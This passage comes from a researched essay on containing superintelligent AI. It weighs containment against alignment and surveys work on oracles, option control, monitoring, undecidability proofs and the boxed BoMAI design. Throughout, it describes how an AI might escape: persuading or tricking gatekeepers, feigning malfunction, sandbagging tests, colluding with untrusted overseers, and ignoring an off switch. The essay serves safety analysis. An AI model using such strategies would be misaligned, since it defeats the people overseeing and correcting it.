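Containment could greatly reduce this risk even if it were far from perfect. If it fails only one time in ten, the 1 becomes 0.1 and the risk falls by nine-tenths, to about 2.6%. If it fails half the time, the risk falls to about 13%.

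The same calculation shows the value of alignment. If developers used no containment but reduced the failure rate of alignment from 50% to 10%, the risk would fall from 26% to about 5.2%. With both improvements, it would be about 0.5%. On these assumptions, each method is worth pursuing even if the other works quite well.

The 10% failure rate has to cover every superintelligence that anyone runs, for as long as it remains dangerous. This is much harder than containing a single system for a short time. Suppose that 20 systems exist, that each has a 1% chance of a containment failure every year, and that the failures are independent. All the barriers must then hold for 20 × 10 = 200 system-years during a decade, and the chance of at least one failure is:

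1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%

These figures are also only illustrations, and a failure here means that a system gets past its barriers, which may not lead to a catastrophe. Still, a small yearly risk adds up quickly. The chance of at least one failure would pass 50% during the fourth year. To keep that chance to 10% over the decade, each system's yearly failure rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one failure in roughly 1,900 system-years.

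Suleyman's phrase "in perpetuity" makes the requirement even harder to meet, because at any constant failure rate above zero, a failure eventually becomes almost certain. If containment kept improving, so that the yearly failure rate for each of the 20 systems started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of any failure would never exceed about 33%, however long people ran them. But the systems would probably also become more capable over that time, which would tend to raise the failure rate.

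### What happens if failures are not independent

Suppose that all 20 systems depended on the same security software, and that the only danger was a flaw that would release all of them at once. If the chance of such a failure were 1% a year, the chance of any failure in ten years would be only about 10%, compared with 87% when the systems fail independently. The average number of escapes would be about two in either case. But people might be able to deal with one escaped system at a time, while 20 at once could overwhelm them. Using different barriers for each system would make failures more frequent but less likely to happen together.

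The six conditions in the fault tree may also depend on each other. Barrett and Baum expect the speed of takeoff to affect both containment and goals. A rapid takeoff would leave people no time to strengthen their barriers. It would also rule out adjusting the system's goals through training while it was improving.

Suppose that one takeoff in ten is rapid, that containment and alignment both fail in every rapid takeoff, and that containment never fails otherwise. Suppose also that alignment fails in about 44% of the slower takeoffs, which keeps its overall failure rate at 50%. Containment and alignment each fail as often as before, but alignment now fails whenever containment does. The total risk is about 5.2%, twice the earlier figure, though containment still removes most of the risk.

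Conditions that help containment could instead make alignment harder, in which case the two would be less likely to fail together. Barrett and Baum note that creating a seed AI earlier might make its takeoff slower and easier to contain, because the available hardware would be less powerful, but would also leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals.

The difficulty of containing a system may also depend partly on what it believes and wants. In a September 2026 essay, Suleyman wrote that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity was already a greater challenge than people had ever faced, and that controlling a system that believed it might be conscious and have rights "may well be impossible" (quoted in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*). TecnoAndroid reports that he considers this a hypothesis that researchers should test. A barrier could still be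 designed to work whatever a system's motives were, but it would be more likely to fail against a system determined to get out.

### Seven assumptions about human advantages

Containment needs people to hold advantages over a system, such as control of its hardware, power supply and channels to the outside. The case for making containment the main protection depends on seven assumptions about these advantages, and there are objections to all of them.

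1. People act in time. They need to have strong enough barriers in place before a system becomes capable of defeating them. Their advantage is that they exist first and can decide when to switch the system on. Barrett and Baum describe a soft takeoff as slow enough for people to intervene, while a hard takeoff gives them no opportunity. If the takeoff were hard, only barriers that people had built beforehand would help.

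2. The boundary has no opening. People design the hardware and decide how to connect it, but they have to find every route by which a system could affect the outside world, while the system needs to find only one. Barrett and Baum, following Bostrom, mention that a superintelligence might interact with the world in ways its designers did not anticipate. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, argues that the central challenge in restricting an AI's options is that it could use strategies that humans would be unable to think of.

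3. The system does not win over its gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a person who decides what a contained system may receive, send out or do. Barrett and Baum's examples of failure include a system that persuades or tricks such a person, and one that pretends to malfunction so that people temporarily disable its containment. Gatekeepers have the advantage that they can simply refuse, even if they cannot answer the system's arguments. But if they came to believe that the system was conscious, some might think it was wrong to keep it confined.

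4. The system is useful without gaining influence. If a contained system were useless, its developer would have little reason to run it and competitors would have a strong reason to remove the barriers. Suleyman hopes that narrower systems can avoid this problem. He reports that a Microsoft diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors managed at most about 20%. This shows that a system can be valuable without general control over anything, but it is far less capable than a superintelligence. Advice about one patient also gives a system little power. A system that designed new factories or wrote important software could have much more influence through the people who used its work, especially if they could not understand it well enough to check it.

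5. People can stop the system if it gets out. They may still control the power supply and most of the world's computers, and could use these to shut down the escaped system and any copies. This would make up for some weakness in the barriers. If systems got past the barriers one time in five but people stopped half of them, containment in Barrett and Baum's wide sense would fail one time in ten. People would have to act before the system gained a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's view that nobody could even deter it at that stage.

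6. Every developer contains its systems for as long as necessary. Suleyman thinks that all of humanity would have to cooperate, but he also describes a collective action problem in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. Developers would therefore be under pressure to weaken their barriers, even if they would all prefer a world in which everyone kept them. Governments might be able to remove this pressure by imposing the same rules on everyone, as long as they could detect developers who broke them.

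7. The people in charge use the system well. Barrett and Baum's model ends with a superintelligence acting unsafely, so it leaves out deliberate misuse by rulers or companies. Suleyman asks who gets to judge whether the people building AI are acting for humanity, and he calls containment, alignment and safety "basics but not enough". Courts, elections and competing governments might restrain those who control a contained superintelligence.

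## Arguments against relying on containment, and the replies

The main argument against relying on containment is that a superintelligence could find ways past its barriers that people never thought of. Critics also argue that a fully isolated system would be useless, that a contained one would give its keepers too much power, and that confinement might wrong a system that has interests. Several of these arguments are much weaker for AI at or near the human level, where some researchers think containment could do the most good.

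### Strategies that people cannot foresee

To illustrate his argument about speed, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asks readers to imagine being confined to their house with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argues, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At that ratio, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next message while a master spent one minute reading the last one, and more than 900 years while the master slept for eight hours.

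MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. But an AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster, since a single thought may take a huge number of switching operations. Extra speed also need not bring extra information. Vinge's prisoner could spend centuries on a plan and still be unable to check what was outside the door. One of MIRI's examples of rapid progress is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human, without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules, so the program could learn everything it needed by playing against itself.

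Bostrom's version of the argument, which does not depend on speed, is that a superintelligence would have so many sophisticated strategies available that "sooner or later, it will out" (quoted by Carlsmith). Carlsmith calls this the problem of superhuman strategies. People could not have thought of some of these strategies, so nobody can block them in advance, but a guard might still notice one in progress. Other strategies would not look dangerous to people even as they watched them, so human guards would not help either.

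Familiar strategies can also be too numerous to block. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other guarding it. The guard could have thought of any one way to steal it, but might realise that there were too many to prevent and that most would look innocent until it was too late.

Yampolskiy (2020) writes in *On Controllability of AI* that researchers generally agree that capability control is at best temporary. He adds that where humanity's existence is at stake, there is "no such thing as partial safety". The second claim is too strong, because even an imperfect barrier could greatly reduce the risk.

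Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people call something "impossible" either because they have a mathematical proof or because they cannot see any way to do it. The argument from unknown strategies shows only that nobody can see how to build a barrier that would reliably hold a superintelligence. This is a good reason to distrust any particular barrier, but it does not prove that every possible barrier would fail.

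### Whether intelligence brings power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a very intelligent system would necessarily get its way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than people were thousands of years ago, mainly because of better technology rather than better brains. Anyone trying to control an AI would have this technology too, including other AI.

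On this view, people can limit an AI's power without making it less intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar engineering methods, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the access it needs. They expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work. They also think companies would not normally let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones.

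They go further and predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a gatekeeper would have less to fear from a superintelligence than Vinge's story suggests. But a containment plan that relied on this prediction would fail if the prediction was wrong.

The argument from unknown strategies does have a gap, because intelligence is not the same as power. A brilliant mathematician in a locked cell is not especially hard to hold. But this supports containment only while people keep the power for themselves. A company that put an AI in charge of its factories, accounts and security would give it power without the AI having to escape. A good record in minor decisions would also be little evidence that the system could be trusted with major ones if it had reason to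 behave well until it had more to gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give people time to correct mistakes. Their reply is much more convincing if that happens than if a system becomes superintelligent within weeks.

### The cost of complete isolation

Chalmers's idea of confining AI systems in leakproof simulated worlds shows how hard it is to isolate a system completely and still use it. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of his talk on the idea, he wanted developers to go slowly, allow no outside input and provide no "red pills", which in *The Matrix* reveal to people that their world is a simulation. The developers would have to watch the simulation without letting the systems inside detect their reactions, or the systems could learn how to manipulate them.

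Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* that even watching an AI confined to a simulated world lets some information out. If a developer copied a drug design from that world and gave the drug to real patients, the system would have affected the outside world even if it did not know anyone was watching.

A one-way window would still remove much of the danger, because it is hard to manipulate people without knowing anything about them. But most useful work requires outside input. A system that knew nothing about the human body could hardly design a drug for it. Current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including psychology, computer security and proposals for boxing AI. A system trained this way could not satisfy Chalmers's conditions.

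Vinge thought that rules built into a machine's mind would involve a similar trade-off. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous version.

But some tasks need much less trust than others. A simple computer program can check a formal mathematical proof, so people could accept the proof without trusting the system that found it. Nobody can check a national economic plan this way. A government would have to try it, and by then the system would already have influenced millions of people.

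### Oracles

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine the oracle, an AI that only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, as a compromise between full isolation and free action. They think an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI, but that even an oracle would be difficult to control.

Keepers could make an oracle safer by allowing only very short answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 20 of them can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. This is enough to pick one chemical from a list of a million but far too little to contain a sizable computer program. Keepers could also restore the oracle to its original state after each question so it could not remember earlier ones.

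Neither method limits the consequences of an answer. If a government asked whether a new vaccine was safe for everyone, a single false "yes" could do immense harm. Resetting the oracle would make it harder for it to carry out a long plan, but identical copies with the same aim might still coordinate their answers without communicating.

An oracle might also have dangerous goals. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle must have some way of selecting a few correct beliefs from many incorrect ones. He regards this as a process with the goal of accuracy. An oracle with that goal might have reason to seek more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

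This argument moves too quickly from selecting correct answers to wanting things. A pocket calculator gives the right sum instead of infinitely many wrong ones, but it has no reason to take over the world. A superintelligent oracle might be more like a calculator or more like an ambitious scientist, depending on how developers built it. They would need to know about its motives to be confident that it was like a calculator, so the oracle does not really avoid the alignment problem.

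### Carlsmith's account of option control

Carlsmith thinks limiting an AI's options is most promising before it becomes superintelligent. People can reduce the chance that an AI's attempt to seize power would succeed, or make cooperation more attractive to it.

Developers can try to limit an AI's options by not training it in dangerous skills or by removing dangerous knowledge afterwards, but they also need to find out what it can do. A system might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers might notice this if they could predict the score it should get from its size and training. But they cannot make a superintelligence safe by keeping it below human level at persuasion or hacking, because it would then no longer be a superintelligence.

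An AI's options also depend on its environment, which includes the developer's computers and the rest of the world. Carlsmith compares the protections in this environment to those of a prison, where guards provide oversight and bars provide a fixed barrier. Although oversight has its own problems, guards only have to recognise an escape attempt when it happens, while the prison's designers have to anticipate every attempt.

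| Problem | What could happen | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | People cannot afford to check every action | Use trustworthy AI to check more of them |
| Latency | A warning comes too late | Spend more on fast, automatic checks |
| Adversarial behaviour | An AI hides its abilities, or an AI overseer ignores a dangerous action | Test overseers with fake dangerous actions |
| Opacity | Nobody understands what the AI is thinking | Develop better tools for examining its internal workings |

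Carlsmith illustrates scarcity with an AI that needs to take only five harmful actions unchecked. If overseers check a random one in every thousand actions, the chance that they miss all five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one, they would have to check about 45% of the AI's actions.

If the system needed to take a thousand harmful actions, the original rate would give the overseers about a 63% chance of checking at least one. Catching one would still not help if the system finished before they responded, for example because the person who reviewed the warnings was away until the next morning. Stopping the system could also be dangerous. If it was helping to fight a war, the enemy might invade as soon as people switched it off.

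### Trusted and untrusted help

Carlsmith expects that people would need superhuman help to contain a full superintelligence, both to recognise its strategies and to build strong enough barriers. The problem is finding help they can trust. He calls people or AI "trusted" if developers can assume they are not plotting against them, and gives a relatively weak system like GPT-4 as an example. Another copy of the contained system would be untrusted, because the two might work together.

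Developers could test an untrusted overseer by showing it fake dangerous actions and checking that it reports them. This works better on overseers than on the systems they watch. A system that wants to escape can ignore almost every opportunity, in case it is a trap, and wait for a good one. An overseer that wants to help it escape must stay silent about genuine attempts, so it cannot avoid being caught by reporting nearly everything. But a superintelligence might find ways of colluding that people could not recognise, and the overseer was needed because people might not recognise dangerous behaviour themselves. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted AI in this situation "extremely dicey".

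Testing the barriers has a similar limit. If an escape would take five steps, a test team can try each step separately, so that a successful attempt does not lead to a real escape. But the team would need to be about as capable as the system, and it might still miss something. Carlsmith gives the example of a prisoner, Bob, who tries very hard to escape and fails. Bob's failure is some evidence that Fred, who is equally intelligent, will fail too, but Fred may think of something that Bob did not.

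Carlsmith proposes proceeding in stages. People would first contain AI that is too weak to take over but good enough to speed up safety research. They would use its work to learn how to shape the motives of somewhat more capable systems, which could then help with the next generation. He thinks people can rely heavily on option control in the early stages but probably need a mature science of motivation control by the time they build a superintelligence.

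This plan assumes that AI will be very useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to contain. But the skills needed for that research may overlap with those needed to escape, since a good way to improve a barrier is to work out how to defeat it. Carlsmith also expects AI abilities to be uneven, so a system that was roughly human-level overall might be superhuman at something dangerous. And if AI improved very quickly, people might have little time to use the weaker systems before they had to contain much stronger ones.

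### Power for the people in charge

Successful containment could make it easier for the people in charge of a system to seize permanent power, because the system would be less likely to turn against them. Vinge mentions Drexler's remark that governments with another powerful technology, nanotechnology, might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Containment alone does not prevent someone from using a system to seize power. Aligning the system with its owner's wishes has much the same problem, but a system that shared the values of humanity as a whole might refuse to help.

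Containment does give other people chances to intervene. A rule could require representatives of several institutions to approve each use of the system, and outside inspectors could keep a record of every question and answer. A system that could copy itself anywhere and act on its own would be harder to supervise. But these safeguards would work only while the representatives and inspectors stayed independent, and a government strong enough to appoint all of them could abolish the rule.

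The law could also hold developers responsible for what their systems do. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, recommends strict duties of oversight and a requirement that developers have enough money to pay for potential harm. He warns against making the AI legally responsible, because its makers could then avoid blame while victims tried to claim damages from a machine that owned nothing. These rules could make a company more careful, but courts could hardly enforce them against people who had already used a superintelligence to take over the state.

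### Alignment first

If containment is only temporary, people will eventually need AI with good goals, so they may do better to focus on alignment from the start. This is close to Bostrom's position. Yampolskiy adds that developers will probably have to shape a system's motives while designing it, because it may be too late after deployment.

One proposal comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences but be uncertain about what they are. It would then have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot has chosen a hotel for its owner, and *U* is the value of the booking to her. The robot can make the booking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait for her to decide. If she always makes the right decision:

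E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the average value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without asking. In Russell's example, *U* is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so going ahead is worth 10 on average. If the robot waits, there is a 40% chance the owner will stop it and a 60% chance she will approve a booking worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

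A robot that was certain *U* was positive would gain nothing by waiting. The result also depends on the owner's judgement. If she stopped every bad booking but also rejected half of the good ones, waiting would be worth only 9, and the robot would do better to go ahead. A superintelligence could have both reasons to ignore its off switch, because it might know almost exactly what people wanted and know that they often made poor decisions.

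Developers would still have to build a machine that had the aim Russell describes and find a way to check that it did. Containment could protect them while they tested it, but tests of a weaker system might not show how a superintelligence would behave.

### Not building superintelligence

Despite its pessimism, MIRI thinks that an aggressive enough policy response could prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that countries should agree to stop developing AGI. They want international supervision of the powerful chips that AI requires, and suggest that this could apply to anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They think governments must be prepared to enforce the agreement by military means.

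A ban on superintelligence would replace the problem of controlling it with the problem of stopping people from building it. Governments at least have experience controlling people, and inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can discover an AI's goals. Chesterman cites the bans on human cloning and on biological and chemical weapons as positive examples. He reports that about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely.

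Chesterman doubts that prohibition alone would stop the technology, because developers could work in secret or move to another country. Lawmakers would also struggle to define which systems were too much like a human mind. A limit on chips would avoid this difficulty but could become less effective as researchers found ways to train equally capable systems with fewer chips.

A ban on superintelligence would not have to cover weaker AI, so developers could keep using contained systems below the limit. That would fit Carlsmith's plan quite well, because people would have longer to learn from AI they could still control.

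### Cooperation and legal rights

Trying to control a superintelligence could also make it an enemy. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *The Problem of Superintelligence* (2019) that the attempt might bring about the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He thinks the problem is mainly political, and that humans and AI would need to find a way to live together in peace even though each could harm the other.

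In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that without these rights, humans and AI could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to attack even though both would prefer peace.

Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side and a war in which both attack is worth 1 to each. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose reliable contracts allow the two sides to trade, which adds 5 to the value of peace for each. Peace is then worth 8, and neither side has a reason to attack a peaceful partner. A side that expected an attack would still do better by fighting, so trade would not be enough without some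 trust.

Carlsmith also wants to reward cooperation, but he is most optimistic about doing so with weaker AI, because a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could take whatever people offered. Developers might not know what a system wanted, although they could save a copy and reward it later, when they had better tools for understanding its motives. The system would also have to believe the offer, and people have already made false offers to AI. A system that could get most of what it wanted from few resources would be the easiest to reward. Even then, another AI planning a takeover might offer it more.

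Rewarding a system for cooperating can also conflict with containing it. Property, legal rights or greater freedom might persuade it to cooperate, but it could use them to gain power.

Chesterman opposes legal personality for AI at present, even though courts already recognise companies and a river in New Zealand as legal persons. He would allow an AI to trade or organise deliveries on behalf of people, who would remain responsible for what it did. He doubts that a superintelligence would have to obey human law, because it might predict and defeat any attempt at enforcement. This difficulty is equally serious for Salib and Goldstein, since a contract gives people little protection against a party that can safely ignore the court.

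### Whether confinement could wrong an AI

It would normally be terribly wrong to keep a person in a sealed room for life because they might be dangerous. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that many safety measures, including constraint, deception, surveillance and alteration of the mind, would raise serious moral questions if used on humans. They find a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI that may have interests, and recommend looking for measures that do both.

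The objection applies only if an AI has interests that people can harm. Chesterman writes that machines do not suffer but only simulate a response, and that no system has yet shown evidence of consciousness. Carlsmith expects AI to matter morally in some way, and is seriously concerned that people might create such beings and then control both their motives and their options. He especially opposes threatening AI with punishment, both on moral grounds and because he fears that conflicts in which powerful agents threaten each other could lead to some of the worst possible futures.

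Alignment faces the same objection, since changing what a being wants may interfere with it more deeply than restricting what it can do. Containment also does not have to be cruel. Developers could store a system instead of deleting it and try to give it good conditions while they studied it.

People accept quarantine for someone who has done nothing wrong but may carry a deadly disease, provided it is humane and lasts no longer than necessary. The same reasoning could justify confining a potentially dangerous AI while people investigate it. Confining it forever would be much harder to justify, particularly if nothing it did could convince them that it was safe.

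## What mathematical results show about containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use a mathematical proof to argue that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof is correct, but it shows only that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people, which is a narrower result than the title suggests. Other researchers have proved more encouraging results, including one about an AI in a sealed room and one about a robot with an off switch. Those results depend on the machine's goals as well as on what people can do to it.

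### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that counts to ten will obviously halt, and one that counts upwards without limit will not. Other programs are much harder to predict. One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Anyone who could tell whether this program halts would know whether the conjecture is true.

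In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing's proof uses an idealised computer, now known as a Turing machine, which follows a finite list of rules and has unlimited memory. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they describe it as undecidable because no single procedure always finishes and always gives the correct yes-or-no answer.

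To see why, suppose that a programmer had a perfect halting checker. She could use it to write a program called Contrary, which reads the code of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program would halt when run on its own code. Contrary then runs forever if the result is that the program would halt, and halts if the result is that it would run forever. When she runs Contrary on its own code, the checker's result is about that same run, and Contrary does the opposite. The result is wrong either way, so the checker cannot be perfect.

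Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same argument to tests of whether an AI is aligned. They imagine a model that contains a copy of its developers' test. The model runs the test on itself and, if it passes, gives a bad answer to at least one question. So no test can be right about every possible AI.

### The proof about harm

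Alfonseca and colleagues describe containment with two functions. In their notation, *R* is a program and *D* is its input, which for a superintelligence might be as complex as the state of the world.

- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(*R*, *D*) stops *R* if Harm returns TRUE, and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

Control relies on Harm, so the proof focuses on showing that Harm cannot exist. It uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I* and runs *T* on *I*. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people. *T* cannot hurt anyone by itself, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world.

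The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. It must then be right about HaltHarm, whatever *T* and *I* are.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise does not. Harm therefore returns TRUE exactly when *T* halts.
4. This means that Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

For example, if *T* were a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm was dangerous.

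To connect this proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and that at least one of the things it could do would harm people. The first assumption is plausible, since Turing pointed out that even a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and a rubber can, in effect, carry out any program by hand. The assumptions extend the result to a single system. If an AI can run any program it finds in its input, no checker can correctly predict for every input whether that AI will do harm.

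Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues were more cautious in the published paper than in their preprint of the same title (2016). In the preprint they called containment impossible in principle, while in the published version they referred to "total containment". They also accepted in the later version that approximate methods could make the rate of wrong decisions as small as desired, though never zero.

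### Every program and a particular program

It may be possible to predict what a particular program will do, even though no method can do this for every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Proving that a particular AI was safe might be easy, very hard or impossible, and the halting problem does not determine which.

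Alfonseca and colleagues use another example, the busy beaver, to show how hard such questions can be. Among all Turing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols on an empty tape before halting. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2021 nobody had proved which five-state machine was the busy beaver. The best candidate, found in 1989, ran for 47,176,870 steps before halting. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that predicting whether a superintelligence would do harm is harder still.

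In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the 1989 candidate was the champion. So people had answered a particular case of an undecidable problem, as CSER would expect, but it took them 35 years, and the machines involved are far simpler than any useful AI.

The containment claim also relies on a very demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if people have a strategy that stops it when they have reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Locking the computer in a vault and cutting off its power would not qualify, because that would also prevent harmless actions. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, by contrast, containment succeeds whenever it keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, even if the system becomes useless.

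The proof rules out a gatekeeper that lets every harmless action through and stops every harmful one. It does not show that boxing must fail, because a barrier can work without anyone predicting what the program behind it will do.

### The cost of a cautious checker

A checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program if people accept that it will also block some harmless ones. Suppose the only harm that certain programs can do is to open a floodgate. The checker could spend up to a minute trying to prove that a program will never open it, and block the program if it finds no proof.

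| Program | Would it open the gate? | Cautious checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a list of rainfall figures | No | Allow |
| Opens the gate immediately | Yes | Block |
| Looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture up to 1 million, and opens the gate if it finds one | No | Allow, after trying every number |
| Does the same search without an upper limit | Only if the conjecture is false | Block |

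The checker might be wrong to block the last program, but blocking it would not cause a flood. The errors that Alfonseca and colleagues consider unavoidable can therefore all be false alarms.

False alarms still make the checker less useful. If it could prove the safety of only 60 out of every 90 harmless programs, people would lose the use of the other 30. If it could prove the safety of only one, they would have little reason to use the checker. A superintelligence might be especially hard to check, because people would most want plans from it that they could not have worked out themselves.

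Melo and colleagues suggest checking each answer instead of the whole program. A separate judge program would examine the answer and replace it with a safe dummy answer if it fails the check. As long as the AI always finished its calculation and the judge was always right, no bad answer could get out, even if the AI had terrible goals. Melo and colleagues accept that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. A program can easily check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but checking whether an unfamiliar drug will cause cancer in 20 years is much harder.

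### Restricted programs

Engineers already use mathematics to prove that some programs behave correctly, a practice known as formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, citing train scheduling, but argue that such methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need all of these to help with problems as hard as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

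CSER replies that developers could build an AI that did not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. This is a good answer to the mathematical argument, since a program can be predictable even if it is written in a general-purpose language. CSER notes that researchers have verified an entire operating system.

A proof about computer code is a weaker answer to the practical problem, because it cannot settle whether a plan for stopping an epidemic would harm people. That depends on biology and on how millions of people would react. CSER itself warns that complex programs may have unintended consequences, which could be a great source of risk.

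Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from components that developers have already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. If such a system accepted inputs of a fixed length of *L* bits, developers could in theory check it by trying all 2ᴸ of them. But even 300 bits, fewer than 40 ordinary characters of text, would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

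Halting is also easier to guarantee for a single answer than for an agent. A typical neural network does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. An agent may run the same network repeatedly until its output indicates that the task is complete, which might never happen. Developers can guarantee that the agent halts by limiting the number of runs, but it will then leave some long tasks unfinished.

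In a recent preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that these restrictions are not enough. He claims that no infallible checker can both recognise every safe system and work in a reasonable time. The cautious checker does not recognise every safe system. He accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but not that they can verify every finite system at once.

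He then considers AI that rewrites its own code. According to his proof, no algorithm can tell, for every such system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that an automatic guarantee of safety can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour. Using a second AI to supervise the first would not solve the problem, because the supervisor would have to be about as general as the first and would need checking too.

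This result also concerns every possible system, but developers could require a particular AI to submit a proof with each change to its code and reject any change whose proof failed. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as sacrifices because they limit what the system can become. They do, but containment has always meant limiting a system.

### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some of these functions have a property and others do not, no procedure can decide for every program whether its function has that property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues treat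 superintelligence as such a property.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem does not cover every feature of a machine. For example, anyone can decide whether a Turing machine has five internal states by counting them. Two machines can also compute the same function in different ways, which could matter for intelligence. A program that took a trillion years over each move might play exactly the same chess as a fast one, but nobody would consider it a formidable opponent. If intelligence partly depends on speed, Rice's theorem does not directly apply to it. The objection does not affect the proof about harm, which does not need Rice's theorem.

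People can also recognise a particular system as superhuman without a method that works for every program. For example, AlphaGo Zero's games showed that it played Go better than any person. A superintelligence might be harder to recognise if it deliberately did badly in tests, but the difficulty would come from deception rather than from a limit on what can be computed.

### An AI in a sealed room

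*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proves a result more favourable to containment. It describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an AI that learns to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. A very capable system of this kind would normally have a reason to take over the world, because it could then give itself the maximum reward and stop anyone from interfering. BoMAI's design is meant to remove this reason.

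BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut. BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The episode ends after a limited number of steps. BoMAI tries to maximise only the total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for all the remaining steps.

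Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 at each. BoMAI gets 8 if the operator stays to the end. If it persuades him to leave after six steps and carry out a plan for it, it gets 4.8, even if the plan gives it control of the world. Events outside can't affect its reward for the current episode, so it gains nothing from having power there.

This reasoning has a loophole, because BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and two theories might fit its experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator types. In the other, its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter later. If BoMAI believed the second theory, it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would eventually change the stored number.

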